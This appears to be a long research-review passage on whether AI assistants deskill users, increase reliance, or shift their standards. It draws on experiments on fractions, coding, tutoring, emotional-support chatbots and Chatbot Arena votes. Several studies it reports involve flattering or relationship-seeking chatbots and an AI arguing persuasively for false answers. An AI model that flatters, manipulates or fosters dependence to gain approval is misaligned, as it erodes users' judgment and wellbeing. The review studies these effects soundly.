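A company that removed users' ratings from training could still use them when deciding what to release. The preference model that Han and colleagues built from hearts predicted the results of live tests across ten versions of the assistant, with a correlation of 0.95. They propose using it, together with checks on accuracy and safety, to block versions that users would like less. Choosing versions this way is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, so it could favor a version that had made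 its users less critical by the time the company measured their reactions.

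## Experiments that take the assistant away: skill and persistence

People who can do a task themselves have an alternative to the assistant's answer, and they are often better able to find its mistakes. To test whether assistants weaken people's ability to do a task themselves, researchers give a random subset of participants access to one while everyone works for a while. They then remove the assistant and give everyone the same test. Because access is random, it probably caused any difference in scores.

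Work done with an assistant cannot show how skilled the user is. A student who can solve eight equations out of ten and one who can solve two will hand in identical work if both ask an assistant for the rest. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the session, two thirds of the participants could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. The researchers then used people's speed in the middle part to predict their speed in the final, unaided part. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for those who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

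People can score low on the unaided test without having lost a skill. They may have practiced less than the control group and so learned less, or the sudden loss of help may have disrupted their performance for a few minutes. In the puzzle experiment, people without the AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute between the first and last parts, people with expensive help gained 1.66, and people with cheap help gained 1.32. This is weak evidence that help slows learning, because the largest difference passed only a lenient statistical test and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. Even the people with cheap help improved, so they had not become deskilled. But slower learning can affect how easily users are satisfied as much as lost skill can, because someone who never learns to check an answer may accept the same mistakes as someone who has forgotten how.

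### Ten minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

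| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because it dropped many of the weakest people from the control group but kept similar people in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, since the AI could solve the problems for them.

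In the replication, 667 people took a short unaided pretest, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of both groups. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, in case the change of screen was itself disruptive. The difference in solve rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was about the same among people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%), so a difference in basic ability is unlikely to explain it.

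The evidence about persistence is less consistent. Skipping rose clearly in the first experiment and in the reading experiment, where people answered questions about pairs of short texts. In the replication, the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The measures of skill and persistence also overlap, because a skipped fraction problem counted as wrong. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used the AI solved about 71% in the first experiment, against 82% for the control group, and 79% in the replication, against 83%. Skipping therefore accounts for part of the drop in performance but probably not all of it.

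After the replication, the participants with access to the AI reported how they had used it:

| Reported use | Share of the AI group | Solved unaided | Change since the pretest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | −10 |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 |
| (Control group) | – | 77% | +1 |

Copying answers may do the damage, and asking for hints may be safe, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored the AI worked alone, just as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher, probably because more motivated people turned down the help. If so, less motivated people probably asked for answers more often, and their lower motivation explains some of their low score. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems are a poor measure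 of motivation.

The ten-point fall among people who copied answers isn't clear evidence of lost skill either. The pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems took more steps. The control group practiced harder problems in between, and its scores held steady. People who copied answers missed that practice, so they could have scored lower on the harder test without forgetting anything. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so we don't know whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

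### Did people learn to expect immediate answers?

Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up sooner because AI conditions them to expect immediate answers. If an assistant finishes a task in seconds, users may come to expect the task to take less time, and working alone then feels harder by comparison. They liken this to hedonic adaptation, and add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

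Both explanations are inferences. The experiments recorded answers and skips, and the paper reports no measure of how long people thought a problem should take, how hard the work felt or how much they trusted their own ability. Lack of practice could produce the same behavior. The paper treats skipping as independent of ability because a wrong answer carried no penalty, but someone who cannot see how to begin has little reason to guess. Irritation at losing the sidebar could also explain the skipping, though the control group in the replication lost a sidebar too.

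A more direct experiment would vary the speed of the help, giving one group answers at once and another group the same answers after a minute's wait. If expectations of speed are the cause, the group that waited should later persist longer when working alone. Asking both groups before they work alone how long a problem should take would show whether their expectations had changed.

If the explanation is correct, the change is in *u*, the value of the unaided alternative, rather than in the acceptance threshold *r*. Mira, the office manager with the lease, valued her own summary at 6. Suppose that was 8 for the summary minus 2 for the hour it would take. If months with an assistant lead her to subtract 4 for the same hour, her own version is worth only 4, and she accepts the assistant's faulty one at 5. Her skill and standards haven't changed. The same expectation could make her harder to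 please, since she might lose patience with an assistant that took several minutes to check its work.

### School students and chess players

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students practiced math problems and then took an exam without any aids. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. Another had a chat program based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third had a version of the same program with instructions, written with teachers' input, that were meant to protect learning.

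Practice grades were 48% higher with the unrestricted program than without AI, and 127% higher with the guided one. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted program scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The guided program removed most of this harm. If students without AI had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the unrestricted group would have gone from 59 in practice to 33 in the exam, and the guided group from 91 to nearly 40.

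The guided tutor removed the harm but did not teach students more. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students who used it thought they had done significantly better on the test, but they hadn't. Students with the unrestricted program did not think it had caused them to learn less.

A later study by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors followed chess club members for three months. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Bastani's business school, reports that players who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who received help only when the system provided it improved by 64%. The difference remained weeks after the training ended, so a passing disruption is an unlikely explanation. In interviews, players said they had known that asking too often would hurt their game. Since both groups improved, unlimited help slowed players' progress but did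 not reverse it.

### Programmers and debugging

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 working programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

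The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this could be due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% for people who had used the assistant and 67% for those who had not. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. It was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided. They had not planned the comparison between question types in advance, so it needs repeating.

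Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Twelve people relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged 65% or more, about as well as people who had no assistant. Two of these twelve had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose how to use the assistant, so these results are worth testing in further experiments but don't prove that explanations protect learning.

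Participants in these experiments may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of those told not to use it did so anyway on the first recruitment platform. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other tools and marked decimal answers wrong to discourage calculators, but some may still have used help without being detected.

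### A month of judging the news

In most of these experiments, people have to produce an answer. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, instead had 67 people judge whether news pictures with headlines were real or fabricated, which is closer to checking an assistant's work. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged each item, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. They then judged new items alone.

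Talking with the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed, but there was no sign that they gained a lasting skill. Their accuracy before any help was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, though the margin of error includes no change. On the new items that people judged alone at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the month. This decline came entirely from fabricated items, which people increasingly took to be real. They judged real news about as accurately as before.

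This looks like a loss of scrutiny, but the study can't confirm that because it had no group that judged the news for a month without a chatbot. People may have become bored or tired by the end of a 40-minute session. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the better performance at the start of sessions fits this explanation. It also fits a short-lived dependence on the chatbot. The safest conclusion is that being talked out of particular mistakes did not teach people to avoid new ones.

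The share of people's messages containing phrases of agreement with the chatbot also rose, from 21% to 28.5%. That could be growing deference or a sensible response to a source that kept turning out to be right. The researchers had tested the system on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so participants had little chance to catch an error.

### Help that teaches, and skills that people can afford to lose

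Some AI help does teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practiced mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone who is stuck and has no tutor may therefore learn more with AI than without it.

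Wu and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant's effect on skill depends on how long people work alone. Time spent working alone on each puzzle predicted how much people's ability grew, but the number of times they asked for help did not, once the analysis accounted for that time and their initial ability. A person who tries for two minutes before asking may lose little, whereas one who asks at once misses the practice. Huang and Vishnoi simplify this in their equations by treating every delegated task as missed practice.

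One can also argue that the loss matters little if the tool is reliable and always at hand, because a test that takes it away measures performance in a situation that will seldom arise. People who own calculators have mostly stopped doing long division, and they spend the time on something else. On this view, Liu and colleagues showed that practice improved people's ability to do fractions by hand, which few adults need to do.

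Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions and reading to learn other things, and that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. This argument is strong for children but weaker for an accountant who mastered fractions decades ago. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who supervise an AI's work need the skill in order to see when the work is wrong, a reason that applies to adults as well.

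How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often the assistant errs. Suppose it makes a mistake in 10% of its answers, and a loss of skill reduces the share of mistakes a user catches from 60% to 20%. Undetected mistakes then rise from 40 to 80 per thousand answers. If the assistant errs in only 1% of answers, they rise from 4 to 8. Undetected mistakes double in both cases, but in the second the user may still be better off than when working alone. The argument that deskilling is harmless therefore gets stronger as assistants improve, and it is strongest for work where a program can check the result. It is weakest where mistakes are rare but very harmful, or where the user may one day have to manage without the assistant.

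### Does a less skilled user accept more?

Deskilling lowers both *s*, the share of faults a user notices, and *u*, and the experiments bear on these two quantities to different degrees.

These experiments measure the ability behind *u* fairly directly, because they record what people can do unaided. But *u* affects a decision only through what the user believes about it. The students in Bastani's experiment did not notice that they had learned less, so someone in their position would rate their own work as highly as before and be no more willing to settle for the assistant's. The programmers who had used the assistant were more realistic and reported learning less than the others did. Recognizing a loss of skill might make people more willing to accept the assistant's answer, or it might make them ask a colleague to check it.

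*s* can fall without such awareness, because people don't know about the faults they fail to notice. The closest evidence for a fall is the programmers' weakness in debugging, the skill they would need to catch an assistant's faulty code. The growing tendency to mistake fabricated news for real news is also evidence, with the reservations already given. Lost persistence could have a similar effect, because checking is tedious and someone who gives up early on a fraction problem may also give up early on proofreading.

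None of these experiments shows that losing skill makes people easier to satisfy. Shen and Tamkin tested people on quiz questions, not on answers the assistant had given them, and neither they nor Liu and colleagues asked whether people who had learned less went on to rate an assistant's answers more highly. Skill may not make people better at judging answers, either. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a subject did not reliably judge a model's answers better. If expertise does little to help people judge answers, losing some of it may make little difference to how they rate them.

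Developers may also find little research on the question where they usually look. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Their search did not cover education journals or most human-computer interaction conferences, where much of this work appears.

These experiments also do not show that training for approval causes the loss. They vary whether people have an assistant or how it gives help, but not how strongly its developers rewarded it for pleasing users. A program that printed the answer to each fraction problem would presumably have had much the same effect, though Liu and colleagues blame systems built for short-term helpfulness.

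An experiment like Shen and Tamkin's could add the missing step. After the practice session, everyone would review the same twenty programs from an unfamiliar assistant, ten of them with a planted error. They would mark any faults, rate each program, and say whether they would use it or write their own. Suppose the control group accepted 80% of the sound programs and 40% of the faulty ones. If people who had practiced with AI accepted 80% and 60%, they would have become worse at finding faults. If they accepted 95% and 55%, greater leniency toward all answers would be a better explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the programmers' quiz, researchers would need only about 30 people per group, but for one as small as the effect in the fractions replication, they would need about 435.

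## Experiments over repeated sessions: reliance and preference for the assistant

Taking the assistant away shows what people can do without it, but not whether they come to use it more or think better of it. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions after repeated use. Most research on AI-assisted decisions covers a single session, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). The longer trials mostly concern personal advice and emotional support, where there is seldom a right answer to check against.

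Users may come to rely more on an assistant for at least three reasons. Suppose Mira, the office manager, has the assistant summarize one lease in ten in January and eight in ten by March. Her standards may have dropped, so that she minds its faults less. She may have learned that it summarizes leases well, which alone would not make her easier to satisfy. Or she may now use it out of habit, without considering whether she would do better herself.

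### Choosing the AI again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then assigned each person to one of the two for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in another, and the AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The analysis covers 944 people.

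Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether people had originally asked for an AI or a human. Those who had asked for a human but got an AI did not generally rate their conversation higher than other people rated theirs with humans. But they now thought an AI could give as much emotional support as the people who chose AI had expected at the start.

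The gap of 25 percentage points overstates how much talking with the AI increased people's preference for it. About 68% of those assigned to the AI had already chosen an AI before the conversation, so their preference for it hardly rose overall. In the group assigned to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from people who came to prefer talking with a stranger. The questions before and after differed slightly in wording, so the comparison is approximate. People seem to favor whichever partner they have just tried, and in daily life this helps the AI mainly because it is always available.

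A longer trial, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people for 28 days. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both AI and humans.

| Conversation topics | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
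|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the group that chose its own topics. Only the personal group shifted away from choosing humans significantly more than the non-personal group did. Even in the personal group, far more people still chose a human than an AI.

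The non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily for a month, but this did not make them want to discuss their problems with it. Only people who had tried such conversations came to want them, which fits learning better than a general habit of turning to the assistant. People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end, but this is only a correlation, since people who open up more also receive more validation.

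The groups differed more at the start than random assignment would normally produce, with 31.6% of one and 20.2% of another choosing AI. One possible reason is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The researchers last measured the shift on day 28 of the trial, and in the shorter experiments they measured it immediately after the conversation, so the results don't show whether it lasts. They also did not record whom people actually turned to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that constant availability and companies' business models reinforce the shift, but its main evidence is the same trial.

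### Repetition and personalization

An assistant might win users over faster if it remembers them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

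| Measure | Change per session without personalization | Difference made by personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None detected |
| Perceived competence | +0.14 | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | +0.14 | None detected |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | Lower at first; rose faster with the questionnaire |
| Personal details shared | +0.16 | Rose faster with memory |
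| Appropriateness of its replies | No change | None detected |

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, whether or not the chatbot had any information about the person. Personalization mainly affected how people took advice and how much they revealed. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized chatbots. This cannot be a reaction to the chatbot's memory, which was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the personalized chatbots' different instructions may explain it.

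They attribute the shared increases to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate exposure from anything else that changed over the week, such as the daily topic or people's familiarity with the questions. The 10% who dropped out may also have liked the chatbot less. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed level, which counts against the idea that people simply became more lenient, since leniency should have raised those ratings too.

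On the last day, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. The personalized groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the other participants did. Nobody took this test on the first day, so it allows a comparison between groups but can't show whether five days of conversation made people less critical.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, report a pattern that looks even more like users becoming easier to satisfy. For 14 days, 19 people described everyday events to an emotional-support agent and then talked them over with it. Their descriptions got about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. Their average rating of the agent's helpfulness still rose, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, on a 7-point scale.

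But the agent had also changed. It kept a running summary of each person's themes, corrections and recent days, so it had more context for a short message in the second week than for the same message in the first. The users had also learned how to talk to it. One kept openings as brief as possible, and another had learned to name the emotion outright. A third wrote less because they were tired of repetitive advice. Shorter messages can therefore mean that users have become better at using the agent or that they are disappointed with it.

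The study had no control group, and its 19 participants were those who remained from an original 24. Payment and scheduled check-ins encouraged them to continue, so the steady number of sessions is weak evidence of what they wanted. Ratings of warmth and of feeling understood showed no reliable trend. In the interviews, one participant had grown more accepting of the agent's familiar responses, which may reflect lower expectations. Another could not tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it.

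### Wanting an assistant while liking it less

Users' reliance on an assistant and their approval of it can change separately. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured both in 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. At one extreme it was warm and claimed personal experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal.

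In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the formal ones. This hedonic adaptation made users of the warm versions harder to please. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two kinds and stayed stable over the month.

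Several signs of wanting grew at the same time. The sadness participants reported when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. At the end of the trial, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used the others. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. It was 7 points higher for emotional than for political conversations in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth.

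Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that relationship-seeking behavior caused this pattern in one extra person in every 23. The 23% figure is harder to interpret because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and ordinary fluctuation in people's answers would put some of them in this category anyway. The comparison between versions is stronger because both groups were about to lose access.

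A user who likes the AI less and wants it more brings in less reward over time if the system is trained on ratings after each conversation, but may bring in more if it is trained on return visits. Drift could therefore make users more likely to return without making them easier to satisfy.

Flattery is closer to what training on approval tends to produce. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, often about doubtful choices such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots used the same underlying model.

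People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, so it looks more like a quick response to flattery than a taste that builds up with use. This can't be checked against the group without a chatbot, because that group did not answer the weekly question about advice. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood increased over time, and it increased faster with the flattering chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, perceived understanding declined.

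Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, one flattering conversation led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. If that expectation lasts, it lowers *u*, the value of the alternative. A person might then settle for the chatbot's advice without lowering their standard for it.

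*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes an earlier five-week experiment in which 89 people used an assistant daily for social and emotional purposes and 60 carried on as usual. Attachment and satisfaction rose among the daily users, but self-reported dependence did not measurably increase in either group. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in dependence.

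### Adjusting to an assistant that is always wrong

None of these trials could check whether people's reliance on the AI was warranted. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) could, because it used questions with correct answers, on physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants first answered 30 questions alone. They then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their own answers. The study took place in one sitting, so it tests repetition over minutes, not weeks.

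In the third of four experiments, the AI argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. The researchers told half of the participants the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt very sure of. About 200 people had these conversations, and others saw only a short hint.

| The AI's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
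|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers adjusted to the AI's record. People who got no feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, where people felt unsure about the fifth question, an AI that had given four wrong answers persuaded 89% of those without feedback, and one that had given four right answers persuaded 90%. These participants relied on the bad adviser just as much as the good one, even though they rated the bad one as wrong more often.

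Without feedback, people in that earlier experiment were about as easy to persuade in later conversations as in the first, so repetition alone did not build trust. Trust was high from the start and fell when people discovered errors. In the fourth experiment, when people disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time. A record of right answers may have increased trust in the AI further, but the planned test found no reliable increase, and a fairer comparison made afterward gave only weak evidence of one.

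Within the experiment, this initial trust is a fixed bias, but it could be the result of earlier drift, since many participants had presumably used chatbots before. The AI was also unusual because it argued as persuasively as it could for false answers, which most assistants aren't instructed to do.

### Lower standards, learning or habit

The three explanations for growing reliance predict different responses to a change in circumstances:

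| Change | Lower standard | Learned usefulness | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user finds out that the assistant has become less accurate | Little change in use | Uses it less | Keeps using it for a time |
| An unfamiliar assistant gives answers with the old faults | Accepts more of them than before | Judges them as before | Judges them as before |
| The assistant moves from the toolbar to a separate website | Little change in use | Little change in use | Uses it less |

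The evidence that users lower their standards is weak. None of these trials had people rate the same flawed answers before and after weeks of use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings stayed stable and enjoyment declined, while people who vote on chatbots have given increasingly harsh verdicts. These findings count against a general increase in leniency.

There is more evidence for learning. Jones and colleagues' participants used feedback when they had it, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the people who had wanted a human thought better of AI support after trying it. But what people learn may be wrong. Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a quarrel knows at once whether the reply was comforting, but may never find out whether the advice was good. The rising ratings of competence in *Tailored to you* may be wrong for this reason, because participants got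 no feedback in the trial on whether the chatbot's advice worked.

Habit is the hardest to isolate. The best evidence for something like it is that people increasingly want an AI that they enjoy less, although attachment would also explain this. The evidence from work is ambiguous too. In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service workers could use an AI's suggested replies. They followed the suggestions completely more and more often over the experiment, while partial use stayed about the same. Newer workers and those with lower customer ratings tended to use the AI more, as one would expect if it was most useful to them. But the steady rise could also mean that workers had stopped editing. To find out, researchers would need to test whether workers had come to accept bad suggestions as readily as good ones.

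Learning can also lead to habit, as when Oberman's driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. Something similar happened on a small scale in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Participants who knew their AI had been right four times out of four had the best reason to trust it, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer that they had been very sure of.

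## Blind votes on unchanged models: do expectations of quality fall?

If using assistants lowered people's expectations, they would rate the same answer higher after a year of use than at the start. Ordinary praise and complaints can't show whether this happens, because companies keep changing the assistants. Many users have complained that ChatGPT was getting worse, and its March and June 2023 versions did behave differently on several tasks. To find out whether users have changed too, researchers need people to judge an unchanged model without knowing which model it is.

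The most direct test so far is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request and gets answers from two models side by side. The visitor then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

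Many of the models on Arena were fixed versions, either dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0314, which vendors publish as unchanging, or open-weight models, which developers had released in finished form for anyone to download. Chen and colleagues excluded the 23 names that could refer to different versions over time. This left 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of fixed models. Because these models did not change, if voters reject both answers from the same pair more often in March than in the previous June, the voters, their requests or the website must have changed.

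### What a "both are bad" vote records

The study's voting model is a version of the acceptance rule for two answers. A voter rejects both when even the better one falls below the acceptance threshold *r*:

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose a voter asks for a wedding speech and scores the two answers 6 and 4. With a threshold of 5, she votes for the first. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both. She also rejects both if her threshold stays at 5 but she notices enough extra clichés to take two marks off each speech. Lower expectations would make rejections of the same pair rarer.

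The value of her unaided alternative, *u*, does not affect her vote, because she can reject both speeches without writing one herself. The vote is therefore a more direct measure of standards than a decision at work, but it is weaker evidence of what people put up with when they are short of time.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

On average, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time. For the same pair of models, that rate rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs drew at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

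The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Almost all the votes (92%) are from 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs that Arena matched for about two months or less. The long-run trend is therefore estimated from many overlapping pairs. Among the few pairs that Arena matched over at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

Voters kept favoring the same models. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend. If people had started clicking carelessly, that share would have drifted toward one half. It did fall during the first months of the study period, which began in May 2023, but those months had few votes and covered a small set of early models.

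Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all votes on the site, including those on models that changed, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end. People had become more likely to reject both answers from any given pair of models, by enough to offset the improvement.

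### Checking the questions, the website and the voters

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise, each time recalculating it after removing or allowing for another factor that might have changed.

| What might have changed | How they checked | Rise in rejections (points per month) |
|---|---|---|
| (Main estimate) | All votes on fixed models | 1.71 |
| Requests became harder | Allowed for language, code, math and seven signs of difficulty | 1.63 |
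| Requests became harder | Used only easy English requests without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the old models differently | Used only models whose answers had stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Compared votes only within the periods between 56 changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Traffic surged in the last week | Left out that week | 1.56 |
| Different people were voting | Compared each voter with themselves | 1.90 |
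| Different people were voting | Compared each voter with themselves on the same pair | 2.30 |

The explanation that is hardest to rule out is that users' requests became harder. The public log has labels for each request but not its text, so even the "easy" requests may have become more demanding in ways that the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculated that, to explain away the result, unrecorded features of the requests would have to distort it 36 times as strongly as the recorded features do. This assumes that a complete description of the requests would predict votes only slightly better than the labels do. If it would predict them five times as well, the unrecorded features would need to be only 2.7 times as strong.

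Comparing voters with themselves also has a weakness, because Arena identifies a voter by network address. A family or an office can share one address, and one person can vote from several. The researchers could follow only 6% of voters for at least a month, though those voters cast 29% of the votes.

In their first recorded votes, newcomers were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier votes on record, so most of them probably brought higher standards from elsewhere.

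Rejections also rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which left only 0.19 points. So many separate models seem unlikely to have deteriorated together, but harder requests would affect all of them at once.

### Standards that follow experience

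Chen and colleagues explain the trend with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to this theory, people judge a thing against a reference level formed from all their experience of similar things. When better answers become familiar, the reference level rises and an unchanged answer seems worse. The reasoning is the same as for hedonic adaptation in the recommender models, but it covers judgments of all kinds, not only pleasure.

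In the simplest version, the reference level is the average quality of the answers a person has seen. After 50 answers worth 5, it is 5. One answer worth 9 raises it only to 5.08, whereas 50 more answers worth 7 would have raised it to 6. The votes fit this gradual process, since people were not harsher just after Arena had shown them a strong model. Their standards seem to follow the typical quality of the answers they have seen rather than the single best one.

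A later account, expectation-confirmation theory, holds that satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the customer expected. Richard Oliver developed it in marketing research around 1980. Studies of software have usually measured what people expect of the system they use and how those expectations change with use. On Arena, verdicts on unchanged models became less favorable, so Chen and colleagues argue that people also form expectations from rival products.

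This is plausible, but the study did not record which other assistants the voters had used. The average strength of the models on Arena also rose almost linearly over time, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily. For example, news reports about assistants inventing references could have made people more critical even if the models had not improved. The arrival of a new best model had no consistent effect either. Rejections of fixed pairs rose by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared and fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

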